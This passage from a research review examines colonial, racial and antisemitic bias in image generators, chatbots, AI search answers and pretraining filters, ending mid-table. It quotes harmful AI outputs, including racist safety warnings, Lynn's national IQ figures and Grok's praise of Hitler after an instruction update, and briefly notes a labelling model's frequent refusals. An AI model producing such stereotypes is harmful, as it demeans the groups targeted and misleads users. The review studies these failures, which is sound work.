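| Category | Examples of what counts | Captions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Wrong ethnic group, clothing or activity; a cheerful account of the exhibition | 1,090 | 54.5% |
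| Essentialism | Broad labels such as "tribal"; stock objects that are not in the picture | 832 | 41.6% |
| Othering | People as exotic, violent, primitive or dirty | 568 | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Adults as children, or as happy and in need of care | 535 | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | People as animals, objects or supernatural beings | 221 | 11.1% |

These rates come from 2,000 captions, 20 for each photograph. The researchers then generated more, up to 80 per photograph and 3,839 in total, until they found no new themes. The extra captions supplied examples but did not affect the rates. A caption could receive several labels, and 202 captions had at least three.

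Hand-coding can catch demeaning captions that contain no slurs. One such caption described Congolese adults as children who were trying not to look too different from "regular humans".

The disadvantage is that the results depend on who labels the captions. One team member did all the coding. The others read the captions and agreed on the scheme, but the study doesn't report how often two people would label the same caption the same way. The team acknowledges that infantilisation and othering are especially subjective.

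Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two coders would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 11% of captions as dehumanising. They would agree on about 80% of captions by chance, because neither would label most of them. Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.49. If each coder instead labelled 54.5% of captions as cultural erasure, chance agreement would be about 50%, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A second coder would be most useful for dehumanisation, the rarer and more serious category.

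The 2,000 captions also contain less information than captions of 2,000 separate photographs would, since captions for the same picture tend to be alike. The margin of error on the 54.5% would be about 2 points if all the captions were independent, and about 10 points if all 20 captions for each picture received the same label. Neither margin accounts for the fact that the photographs were not chosen at random.

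### What other photographs would have shown

Alenichev and colleagues did not have Midjourney caption a comparison set of other photographs, so it is impossible to tell how much of each rate comes from a colonial view of the people and how much from the tool's ordinary mistakes. Under their scheme, describing an African garment as a T-shirt counts as cultural erasure, but Midjourney may also misdescribe clothing in other old photographs. Some of the captions they class as dehumanising, such as "baby dragons" and "a great cucumber", suggest that the tool was also making errors unrelated to colonial writing.

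Some world's fairs also had Irish villages, where white performers wore traditional dress, and photographs of them would make a useful comparison. If, to use invented figures, 40% of captions for those photographs showed cultural erasure and 1% showed dehumanisation, the difference between the two groups would be 14.5 points for erasure and about 10 for dehumanisation. These figures are not a forecast, but they show why a high rate is hard to interpret without a comparison.

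Dehumanisation is the category most likely to still show a difference in the comparison, since Midjourney seems very unlikely to turn Irish villagers into monkeys or apes nearly as often as it does the people in the human-zoo photographs. Some of those photographs include real monkeys, so a fair comparison would also need photographs of white people posing with animals.

The organisers of human zoos built the huts and supplied many of the props, so a caption such as "exotic tribal village" may partly describe the set. Studio portraits of Africans from the same decades could show whether Midjourney also describes people this way without that staging. If it used the same words for a Lagos family in their Sunday clothes, it would be responding to the people in the picture.

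### Sora's pictures of New Zealand

Image generators add details that a prompt leaves out, and those details can reveal which pictures they imitate. For *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, the political scientist Hellmann (2025) used OpenAI's Sora to generate scenes from New Zealand between the 1700s and the 1860s. Hellmann kept the prompts short and open so that Sora would supply the details. The same prompt produced nearly identical pictures each time.

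Sora responded to the prompt "New Zealand in the 1700s" with a picture of a forested valley in golden light and a few decorative Māori figures. The picture showed no food gardens or pā (fortified Māori settlements). Hellmann compares it to the work of John Gully, a nineteenth-century landscape painter, and argues that such paintings helped to justify taking the land by making it look unclaimed.

Given the prompt "a Māori in the 1860s", Sora produced a sepia portrait of a man in a cloak against a plain backdrop. It closely resembles the small studio portraits that European photographers sold at the time, often after giving the sitter props. Nothing in the portrait shows that many Māori were then fighting colonial forces that had come to confiscate their land. According to Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa*, Sora's pictures also presented colonisation as peaceful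 and consensual.

The portrait is good evidence that Sora learned from old photographs or modern imitations of them, because the format is so specific. It is weaker evidence of a colonial view of Māori. Most portraits from the 1860s were taken in studios, and Sora might well give a Scottish settler the same sepia tone and plain backdrop. The landscape could instead come from more recent sources, such as tourist photographs and fantasy films that show New Zealand as empty valleys in beautiful light. Colonial artists also sometimes included settlements. Sydney Parkinson, who sailed with Captain Cook, drew a pā in 1769.

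Prompts that change one detail at a time would help. *Synthetic History* (2025) did this for dates, using 30,000 pictures in which three image generators show the same everyday activities, such as listening to music, in ten different periods. Adding nationalities to such prompts would show whether Sora depicts Māori as more passive than settlers from the same decade, and whether "Norway in the 1700s" is just as empty. Hellmann says the sources of the training data are unknown but very probably include digital archives and museum collections.

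### Twenty million forced choices

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) examined how GPT-4o-mini, a small ChatGPT model from OpenAI, compares places. Between March and May 2025, they sent it 20.3 million questions through OpenAI's developer interface. The questions made 311 different comparisons, such as which place has better bread or smarter people, and covered 197 countries, along with states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few places.

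A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The researchers instructed the model to reply with only a name, adding, "You have to pick one." Because the model sometimes favoured whichever place was named first, they asked about each pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost one if it was rejected both times, and otherwise scored zero. A country that won 120 of its 196 pairings, lost 50 and tied 26 would score 70.

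When asked where people are smarter, the model placed every high-income country in the top group, along with China and India. Every African country except Tunisia and South Africa was in the middle or below, and Chad came last. When the researchers asked which neighbourhoods of London, New York and Rio de Janeiro had more beautiful people, the model ranked those with more white or affluent residents higher. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, had already found that models rated people in richer places as more likeable, attractive and intelligent.

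Poorer countries did better on some cultural questions. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", while Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music.

Forced choices exaggerate small preferences. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.1. A temperature of t raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/t, so a 60% to 40% preference for Germany, or odds of 1.5 to 1, would become odds of about 58 to 1. The model would then choose Germany about 98% of the time. The rankings therefore show the direction of the model's preferences but not their strength.

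About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as those about stupidity and ugliness, and least common for subjects such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training with human feedback made the model more careful about judging individuals than about judging societies. But a tie can also mean the model chose the first name each time, so some of the 16% may not reflect caution.

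A ChatGPT spokesperson objected that forced choices and older models do not reflect how people use ChatGPT today, according to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026). This is partly right. When the researchers asked the ordinary chatbot for the best country in the world, it discussed several criteria and did not name a winner. But a company that builds a model into its software often wants a one-word answer, for instance to sort customers or rank destinations, and the individual results may go unread.

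The word "amplifies" in the title of the University of Oxford's announcement, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, goes further than the researchers' evidence. Their audit did not compare the model's answers with its training text or with what people say when they have to choose, so it does not show whether the model is more prejudiced than the people who wrote that text, equally prejudiced, or less so.

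### Five names for bias

Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings through five overlapping kinds of bias:

- *Availability bias* favours places with plenty of easily collected text, especially in English.
- *Pattern bias* repeats common pairings of words, such as "smart" with "Finns".
- *Averaging bias* reduces many different sources to a single impression.
- *Trope bias* recycles clichés, such as the stingy Scot.
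- *Proxy bias* substitutes something countable for a vague quality, such as venture capital for "entrepreneurial spirit".

These mechanisms are plausible, but Kerche and colleagues inferred them from the maps and did not test whether the rankings rose with income, the amount of available text or any other outside measure. The categories can also fit opposite results. The researchers use sparse data to explain both why Iran came first for poetry and why Western Sahara came last for musicians. Iran may also have come first because Persian poetry is exceptionally good.

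### Stories about Schalk and Nompilo

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) looked for similar hierarchies in stories. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to continue two openings, one with a character getting out of bed and the other with the character collecting a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification. They used 12 names that suggest different racial and gender groups, which produced 96 stories. They also asked four questions about economic development, bringing the total to 112 outputs, collected between September 2025 and February 2026.

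Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships (the areas to which apartheid governments confined Black South Africans) or similar places. Their families were poor and had made sacrifices for them, and the fathers of Black male characters were often dead or missing. Characters with Afrikaner names, such as Schalk, had plans and places to study. Across racial groups, women's stories focused on feelings and relationships, and men's on projects and careers.

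McKenna and Tshuma call the stories sympathetic but paternalistic, because Black characters had hardships to overcome while white characters had places to go. A reader might see nothing wrong with any single story and notice the pattern only after reading many.

The evidence for that pattern is thin. Each chatbot continued each opening only once per name, and the paper relies on quoted examples instead of counts. Some of its main contrasts also seem to compare stories that began with different openings. In ChatGPT's story about Mthokozisi Sithole, he makes his bed and steps out into the morning, while Schalk celebrates his results and prepares for university. A character who has just finished school has more reason to make plans than one who has just woken up. Mthokozisi also has ambitions, since he carries a notebook with a business idea and a list of goals.

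The names differ in other ways too. Schalk and Jacobus have no surname, whereas Nompilo Tshuma and Mthokozisi Sithole do. Two of the names, Nompilo Tshuma and Sioux McKenna, belong to the researchers. ChatGPT gave McKenna's namesake an apartment overlooking Central Park in New York when McKenna was logged out, but made her a South African academic reading students' theses when McKenna was logged in. Account information can evidently change a story as much as a name does.

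McKenna and Tshuma call their study exploratory and do not claim it is representative. A stronger version would use perhaps a hundred stories for each name and opening, with the names removed before two people coded the stories for poverty, plans and absent fathers. Coders who knew the names might read the same plot as hardship in one story and resilience in another.

Researchers can also let the model choose the names. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) includes prompts for stories in which one character helps another. In one example, Google's PaLM 2 wrote about a social worker named Sarah who helps a client named Maria find an apartment. One story is weak evidence, but comparing how often each name appears as the helper and as the person in need would show more clearly who has power in the stories.

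In their answers about development, none of the four chatbots mentioned the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's 1972 argument that colonial extraction caused African underdevelopment. The economist Dambisa Moyo's criticism of aid appeared in one of the 16 answers. The chatbots did acknowledge colonialism briefly, and a short answer has to leave out most scholars. A comparison with answers about European development would show whether African thinkers are left out more often than others.

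### Old books, present wealth or missing text

Models might produce these results because they learned from colonial sources, because they reflect present-day inequality, or because they were trained on too little text about much of the world. None of the four studies can fully separate these explanations.

The captions' language plausibly comes from colonial sources, but Alenichev and colleagues say they can only speculate about how descriptions from human zoos reached Midjourney. Some captions include a setting for the picture's shape, which suggests that the tool learned partly from its own users' requests. Users who wanted fantasy pictures could have supplied phrases such as "exotic tribe" and "warrior" quite recently, even if the phrases go back to colonial writing.

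Present-day inequality explains some of the pattern in the stories. Many Black South Africans live in townships, so the setting may reflect where people actually live, much as the word "free" in the Caribbean newspapers reflected the law of slavery. Comparing the stories with census figures would show whether the chatbots exaggerate how common township life is, as other models did with disease rates.

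Uneven coverage is hard to separate from wealth, because rich countries also produce more online text. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models made smaller errors for countries with higher income and more internet use. Depending on the model, income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, and internet use for 8% to 24%. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) also found larger errors where income and internet access were low. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that most models simulated the values of richer populations more accurately.

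Not every geographic effect follows this pattern. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models mentioned a user's location when it was irrelevant. The rate had no significant link to national income or internet use, and only a weak one to university enrolment.

These studies measure accuracy or relevance, not contempt. Too little text about Chad could make a model wrong about its people, but would not by itself make the model call them less intelligent. It might make the model less likely to answer any question with "Chad", so Chad would rank low on both "smarter" and "more stupid". Kerche and colleagues report that their neighbourhood pattern held when they asked where people were uglier, more ignorant or smellier. The model therefore associated poor neighbourhoods with bad qualities, rather than just choosing them less often because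 their names were rare.

The intelligence ranking also looks more like a ranking by present wealth than one copied directly from colonial books. South Korea and Singapore, both high-income countries, were in the top group, as was India. Nineteenth-century European race scientists placed all of these populations below their own, so a model that had copied its ranking from their books would be unlikely to put India level with Britain.

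Of the four studies, the audit offers the best material for a proper test, because Kerche and colleagues have published their full rankings. Other researchers could check whether a country's score depends on its income, the amount of text about it, or its colonial history, while holding the other two constant. Countries whose relative wealth has changed would be especially informative. In 1930 Argentina was fairly rich and Korea was a poor Japanese colony, but South Korea is now much richer than Argentina. A model should rank Argentina higher if it follows old reputations and South Korea higher if it follows present wealth.

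Colonial rule helped determine which countries are poor today, so even a ranking that followed income perfectly would partly reflect it. But that influence would have reached the model through what people now write about the modern economy, and not necessarily through colonial books.

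## Racist polemic in AI search answers

Unlike the country rankings, the best-known case of August 2026 began with ordinary web searches. When people typed into Google that they were alone with an African or an Algerian, they received advice about calling the police in AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google places above its links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put the audience for these answers at more than two billion people, and note that users now see a single answer where they once saw ranked sources and judged them for themselves.

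### "I'm alone with"

A Reddit user first noticed that Google's AI search answers gave racist advice about being alone with members of certain groups. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this on 20 August in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that being alone with another person is a concern only if you feel threatened. A search about an Indian produced similar advice. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* that a search about a Pakistani did too, while the answer about a Briton suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather.

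Other tests covered more groups. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) got a warning when the query named a Muslim, but not when it named a Christian or a Hindu. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) reports that the German broadcaster DW found warnings for Indian, Colombian and South African men, using German and British men as its comparison.

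In France the story spread through a video that the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted on 23 August. Google's answer about an Italian recommended enjoying the Italian charm, but also trusting your intuition if you felt unsafe. The answer about an Algerian gave the police number in its second sentence. Both answers mentioned safety, but they differed in how prominent the danger was and in whether anything pleasant came first.

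Some answers did not fit the pattern. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, cites one about a Haitian that said nationality made no difference. Mitra explains that results probably vary with where and when the user searches, and perhaps also because Google samples from several possible answers. A pair of screenshots is therefore weak evidence on its own. If warnings appeared at random in half of all answers, one comparison in four would show a warning for the Algerian and none for the Italian, and people would share those. But several newsrooms found contrasts in the same direction, which chance is unlikely to explain.

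### Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

The French technology outlet Next repeated the experiment on three chatbots. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, reports that all three favoured the Western nationalities Next tested over several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also presented *gitans*, a French term for Roma people, as dangerous. Saliou attributes this to a form of racism that is common but little recognised.

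Hajdari notes that only Gemini responded to the bare statement. ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only when asked a direct question. The difference matters because someone who types an incomplete phrase into a search box could get such an answer without having asked whether Algerians are dangerous.

The test makes it less likely that the problem was specific to Google's search engine, because three companies trained these models separately, though on similar web text. It does not prove that training was the cause, since chatbots can also search the web, and a direct question about a nationality encourages a generalisation.

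### What Google said and changed

Google replied on X on 20 August that the results were not what they should be and that it was working on improvements. It also said the problem was not specific to any one group. According to Drecksler, Google told Futurism, which published the first report, that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the query about a Briton also contained "alone", but the flag might still have played a part. Perhaps the system answered "I'm alone with" with a warning by default, unless the model had a friendly cliché available, such as British tea or Italian charm. One result supports this idea: a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning after the answers about nationalities had become neutral. Testers could check by searching for people from invented countries. If those searches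 produced warnings as often as searches about Algerians did, a shortage of pleasant stereotypes about Algerians could explain the gap without a hostile one, though the warnings would be just as insulting to Algerian users.

Hajdari reports that by 26 August the original searches led to generic replies or requests for context. The correction may not have reached every language. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) describes Russian searches that returned suggestions for enjoying time with a Belarusian, but advice to find a crowded place or seek help when the person was an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people of the North Caucasus. The answer about Uzbeks had changed in late September from warnings to praise of their hospitality. Life.ru receives money from the Russian government, which has its own disputes with Google, so these results need independent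 confirmation. But correcting answers one nationality at a time would produce this kind of failure, and replacing a menacing stereotype with a hospitable one is a poor fix.

### Training, retrieval or wording

A search tool built on a language model first looks up pages that seem relevant to the user's words, a step called retrieval. It then gives the model passages from those pages, the user's question and some instructions that the company has written. The model assigns probabilities to possible answers:

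P(answer | question, instructions, pages; parameters)

Training sets a model's parameters, but the question, instructions and retrieved pages can change with every request. A biased answer can come from any of these four, and each needs its own remedy.

| Possible source | How to test it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ask the same model with search turned off | Train it further, or change the training text |
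| Retrieved pages | Give the model the same pages for both groups | Choose better pages, or show no AI answer |
| Wording of the question or instructions | Replace "alone with" by "having dinner with"; change one instruction at a time | Rewrite the instruction or safety rule |

The sources can also combine. To separate retrieval from training, a tester could save the pages that the search returns for an Italian and for an Algerian, then give each set to the model with each question. The tester would edit the nationality in the pages to match the question, and run every combination 100 times. These invented figures show the share of answers that contain a warning:

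| Question | Pages found for an Italian | Pages found for an Algerian |
|---|---|---|
| Alone with an Italian | 4% | 34% |
| Alone with an Algerian | 14% | 50% |

Users would see the 4% and the 50%, a gap of 46 points. Changing the pages adds 30 points for the Italian and 36 for the Algerian, an average of 33. Changing only the nationality adds 10 or 16 points, depending on the pages, an average of 13. In this example, better pages would remove most of the gap, but the model would still treat the two men differently even with identical text about them.

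Only Google can run this experiment on its own system, although outsiders could do it with a downloadable model and a search engine. Google made a rougher comparison in July 2026, when users complained that AI Overviews responded differently to people who wanted only a white doctor and people who wanted only a Black one. Google replied that the answer seemed to draw on particular web pages and that Gemini did not answer that way when asked directly, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). This is some evidence that retrieval was the cause, but it is not conclusive, because the two products may also have different instructions. It also does not clear Google of responsibility, since Google's software chose the pages.

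### National IQ figures

Retrieval is by far the most likely source of the answers in an earlier case. In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, looked up the IQs of several countries while investigating the revival of race science. Google's AI Overviews gave 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone.

Hermansson recognised the numbers from the Richard Lynn dataset he was trying to debunk. Lynn, who died in 2023, had been a professor at the University of Ulster. Mind Matters recounts that he was also president for two decades of the Pioneer Fund, which paid for research into racial differences. People of Color in Tech (2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and the search company Perplexity also drew on Lynn's work.

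The Sierra Leone figure is implausible. Test makers scale IQ so that a reference population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. With an average of 45.07 and the same spread, about 95% of Sierra Leoneans would score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. Lynn's samples were also poor. The anthropologist Rebecca Sear pointed out that the estimate for Angola came from 19 people.

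As with the multiplier in the kidney answers, a number this exact identifies the source. The number alone does not show how the source reached the answer, because a model can memorise a table in training or retrieve it from the web. Google's response points to retrieval. The company removed the answers for violating its policies and added that some queries have little high-quality web content to draw on. Gilbert (2024), in *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results*, then found that AI Overviews no longer appeared for such queries, but that Google still displayed Lynn's figures in a "featured snippet", a passage copied from a web page.

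### How polemic differs from dated text

Dated text, such as an old geography book, mostly repeats what its author and readers took for granted, while a polemicist expects disagreement and writes to overcome it. The distinction depends partly on when someone reads the text. For example, Cartwright's 1851 report on drapetomania was polemic when it was published but is now a historical document.

Much racist polemic imitates scholarship, as Cartwright's did. Lynn gave his figures to two decimal places, which suggests careful measurement, and a search tool looking for a country's IQ will find an exact match in a table of national IQs. Mainstream psychologists have little reason to publish a competing table, because they doubt that such comparisons mean much. A critic of the dataset, quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, blamed universities rather than AI, because academics had accepted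 Lynn's work with few questions. That fairly explains how the figures gained respectability, but it does not excuse a company that presents them as a plain answer without Lynn's name.

People are also still producing this material. The Human Diversity Foundation, founded in 2022, is a successor to the Pioneer Fund, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* describes racists on social media who misrepresent current genetic research. A developer can leave out books printed before 1931, but no such cut-off will exclude new articles, which a search tool may find within days of publication without any retraining.

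Polemic can gain acceptance even when a search tool does not endorse it. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, examined AI Overviews on conspiracy theories, including one about "15-minute cities", neighbourhoods where shops and schools are within walking distance. On that topic, 12.5% of the answers presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Treating national IQ the same way would give race science undeserved credibility.

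The "alone with" answers are harder to connect with polemic. They contained no argument about race, and the idea that Algerians or Roma are dangerous could have come from crime reports, forum posts or anti-immigration campaigns as easily as from texts that resemble scholarship.

### Grok's instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. The main cause was the chatbot's instructions. xAI deleted posts and apologised on 12 July, blaming an update to the code that supplied Grok with its instructions and context. It said the update was separate from the language model and had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions to be blunt, not to fear offending the politically correct,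 and to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. These instructions made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

The abrupt change in behaviour supports xAI's account, as does the company's ability to reverse it without training a new model. X posts also served as a kind of retrieved text, so both wording and context shaped the answers, much as the phrase "The Jewish question" led the Polish period model to produce an antisemitic caricature.

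Still, xAI's explanation covers only what triggered the posts. An instruction to be blunt contains nothing about Jewish surnames. Some of that material may have come from the users' posts, but a model that can continue it fluently was almost certainly trained on similar text, and further training had not made it refuse. Giving the same instructions and posts to other companies' models would show how much Grok's training contributed.

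### Biographies of people with Jewish names

Grok's posts were openly hostile, whereas Gutman and Gilead (2026), in *From Myth to Model*, looked for stereotypes of Jewish people in text that contained no hostile statements. Their paper appeared in the May–June 2026 issue of *American Psychologist*, and news outlets covered it in June.

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produce a Jewish and a non-Jewish American name for a man and a woman at every age from 18 to 80. This gave 252 names, including Ethan Katz and Tyler Johnson. The model then wrote a biography of about 100 words for each, with a job, a home and good and bad traits. According to The Jerusalem Post, the prompt told the model to act as a novelist skilled at matching names to characters. The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* reports that the researchers removed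 the names and any reference to religion, then had GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and 378 people rate the characters on dozens of traits.

Raters judged the characters with Jewish names more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and less likeable and less community-minded. The researchers found the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral. High competence combined with low warmth is a familiar stereotype of Jews, and psychologists have measured a similar stereotype of East Asians.

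The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and "consistently" could describe small ones. With 126 biographies in each group, a gap of only a quarter of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. At that size, a randomly chosen character with a Jewish name would outscore one with a non-Jewish name about 57% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

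Occupation may explain part of the gap. In Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), for example, Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst, while his counterpart Curtis Stewart brings history to life and supports other people. Readers may find an analyst clever and a little cold whatever his religion. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Jewish Americans had a college degree, about twice the share among all adults, so some difference in jobs would be realistic. Comparing Jewish and non-Jewish characters in the same occupation would show whether the model also made the Jewish ones colder.

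The researchers next asked the models which famous characters fitted each profile. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that the models matched the profile from Jewish names with Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone, and the other profile with Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson. Gutman and Gilead connect the first group with the antisemitic figure of the puppet master. But popular fiction is full of brilliant, unfriendly men, so a profile of anyone clever and cold would probably produce the same list. When the researchers asked which social groups people associate with those characters' traits, all three models named Jews. The researchers had already told the models that the research was about prejudice, so the answer may show only that the models have learned the stereotype.

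The ratings are better evidence than the list of characters. A request for an invented biography gives a model nothing to look up, so the associations probably came mostly from training and partly from the novelist prompt. Gilead says that for most of history such ideas spread through "pamphlets, caricatures, and rumor". The models may have learned them from digitised pamphlets, but they could instead have learned them from recent novels, television scripts and social media posts.

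## Filtering old and offensive text out of training data

If models learn prejudice from digitised pamphlets and newspapers, one remedy is to remove those documents before training. Developers do this with a pretraining filter, which may be a list of banned websites, a list of banned words, or a classifier that scores each text. Arnett and colleagues, most of them at the French company PleIAs, built a filter for historical text, but its rules would probably pass much of the nineteenth-century racism that is written in a sober tone.

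### Why web filters fail on old books

Lists of blocked websites don't help with scanned books, since harmless and hateful volumes come from the same library site. Lists of blocked words can flag harmless old text because the meanings of words change. Arnett and colleagues found that in one set of historical newspapers, a word now commonly used to insult women always referred to a female dog or another animal.

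Classifiers fail in stranger ways. The researchers took a toxicity classifier built for modern web text, which rates each text from 0 to 1, and ran it on old documents. These were among the texts it rated most toxic:

- A passage of dietary law from the Book of Deuteronomy scored 0.99, possibly because of its archaic language.
- A French text quoting church-bell inscriptions from 1740 and 1753 scored 0.97. It was mostly in capital letters and full of scanning errors.
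- A newspaper report about a man who cut his own throat and then his mother's scored 0.99.
- A page with advice on managing railway workers, an advertisement for baking powder and news of the census also scored very high. It contained the words "fear", "hate" and "army".

All four are false alarms. Because they come from the top of the ranking, they don't show how often the classifier missed real racism. It may well have missed a lot, since it reacted strongly to violent words, which a government minute seldom contains. False alarms are also a bigger problem here than on the web, because there is much less public-domain text.

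### Labelling two million passages

Arnett and colleagues scored passages on five dimensions of harm: race and origin, gender and sexuality (including homophobia), religion, disability, and violence. On their scale from 0 to 3, a passage that only implies a prejudice gets 1, and one that states it clearly but without aggression gets 2. Slurs did not count towards the score, because the researchers wanted to detect prejudice that doesn't depend on particular words. This makes the scale suitable for texts like Cartwright's report on drapetomania.

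The researchers first labelled a few passages from American newspapers by hand (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 15), then looked for a language model whose scores matched theirs. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Claude 3 Haiku often gave a 3 where people had not, and was the most likely to refuse. Llama 3.1's scores were the closest, so the researchers used it to label two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, and published the result as ToxicCommons.

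A few English newspaper passages provide little basis for judging Polish or Latin books, and the researchers say they could not afford to have people check the other labels. Llama was also very sensitive to violence, even in plain descriptions of violent events. It generally scored fewer than 5% of passages above 0 on each of the other dimensions.

### How accurate Celadon is

Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages, which is too slow for a collection of two trillion tokens. The researchers therefore trained Celadon, a classifier with about 140 million parameters, to reproduce Llama's labels. Celadon can label the same number of passages in five minutes. They trained it on 640,808 passages and tested it on about 133,000 others.

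| Dimension | Training passages labelled 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

(The paper captions all five sets of results "Race/Origin", but their order and the accompanying discussion indicate which is which.)

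The plain accuracy figures overstate performance. If the test passages resembled the training passages, a program that gave every text a 0 for race would be right about 93% of the time without detecting anything. Arnett and colleagues call these figures misleading and prefer weighted accuracy, which accounts for how rare the higher scores are, though it still measures agreement with Llama rather than with people.

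Celadon's training data also had few examples of the worst sexism and homophobia. Only about 1,300 passages, or 0.2%, scored 3 for gender and sexuality. When Celadon gets a score wrong, the score is most often one point too low, which suits its makers because they wanted to avoid changing harmless text.

### What happens to a text

The pipeline adds up the five scores, for a total between 0 and 15:

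- If the total is 3 or less and no single score is 3, the text stays as it is.
- If the total is 4 to 6, or the text has a single 3 and zeros elsewhere, it stays with a content warning.
- If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites it.

These rules are lenient towards the writing most relevant to this report. Macaulay's remark about the shelf of European books would probably score 2 for race and origin and 0 for everything else, so it would go into the training data unmarked. A treatise that openly promoted white supremacy but scored 0 on the other four dimensions would get only a warning. A text can reach 7 only by scoring on at least three dimensions, so a report of a religious massacre might reach it more easily than a work of race science. Using the highest single score instead of the total would fix this.

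Llama also writes the warnings, in the same language as the text. It is instructed to give cultural, ethical, legal or moral reasons why the text may be harmful, but the instructions do not include Celadon's scores. If Llama finds nothing wrong, its note saying so stays in the data.

Llama rewrites the texts under instructions to remove the prejudice and keep the style. When a text contains only prejudice, Llama turns it into an argument against prejudice. A model trained on the results would learn from Victorian prose expressing opinions its author never held, which the makers of period models want to avoid.

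Arnett and colleagues did not report training a language model on the treated text. In 2025 the PleIAs team used Celadon in preparing Common Corpus, and Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on it. They trained the smaller one, with 350 million parameters, on a filtered half of the corpus. They tested both models on grammar and common-sense reasoning, and the models performed about as well as others of their size. Those tests don't measure whether the filter made the models less prejudiced.

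### The word list behind C4

Most of the evidence on what filters remove comes from modern web text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the web collection C4. Its makers had deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words that was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. Judging by word use, only 31% of a sample of the removed pages were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or not sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

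Dodge and colleagues also used a model trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. This disparity explains only part of why African American English is so rare in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of the remaining pages and would have made up about 0.11% without the word list.

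The rule deletes a whole text for a single listed word, so it would leave few novels in the training data. Longer texts have more chances to contain a listed word. The 30 million deleted pages contained 42 billion tokens and were on average more than three times as long as the pages that remained.

### Seven filters and four groups of people

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared filters more systematically. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers disclosed less about their filters over time. The reports on GPT-4, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention a filter for harmful text.

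They then ran seven filters on five samples of the web from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. To see whose names the filters removed, they looked up the people named in the text in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

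| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
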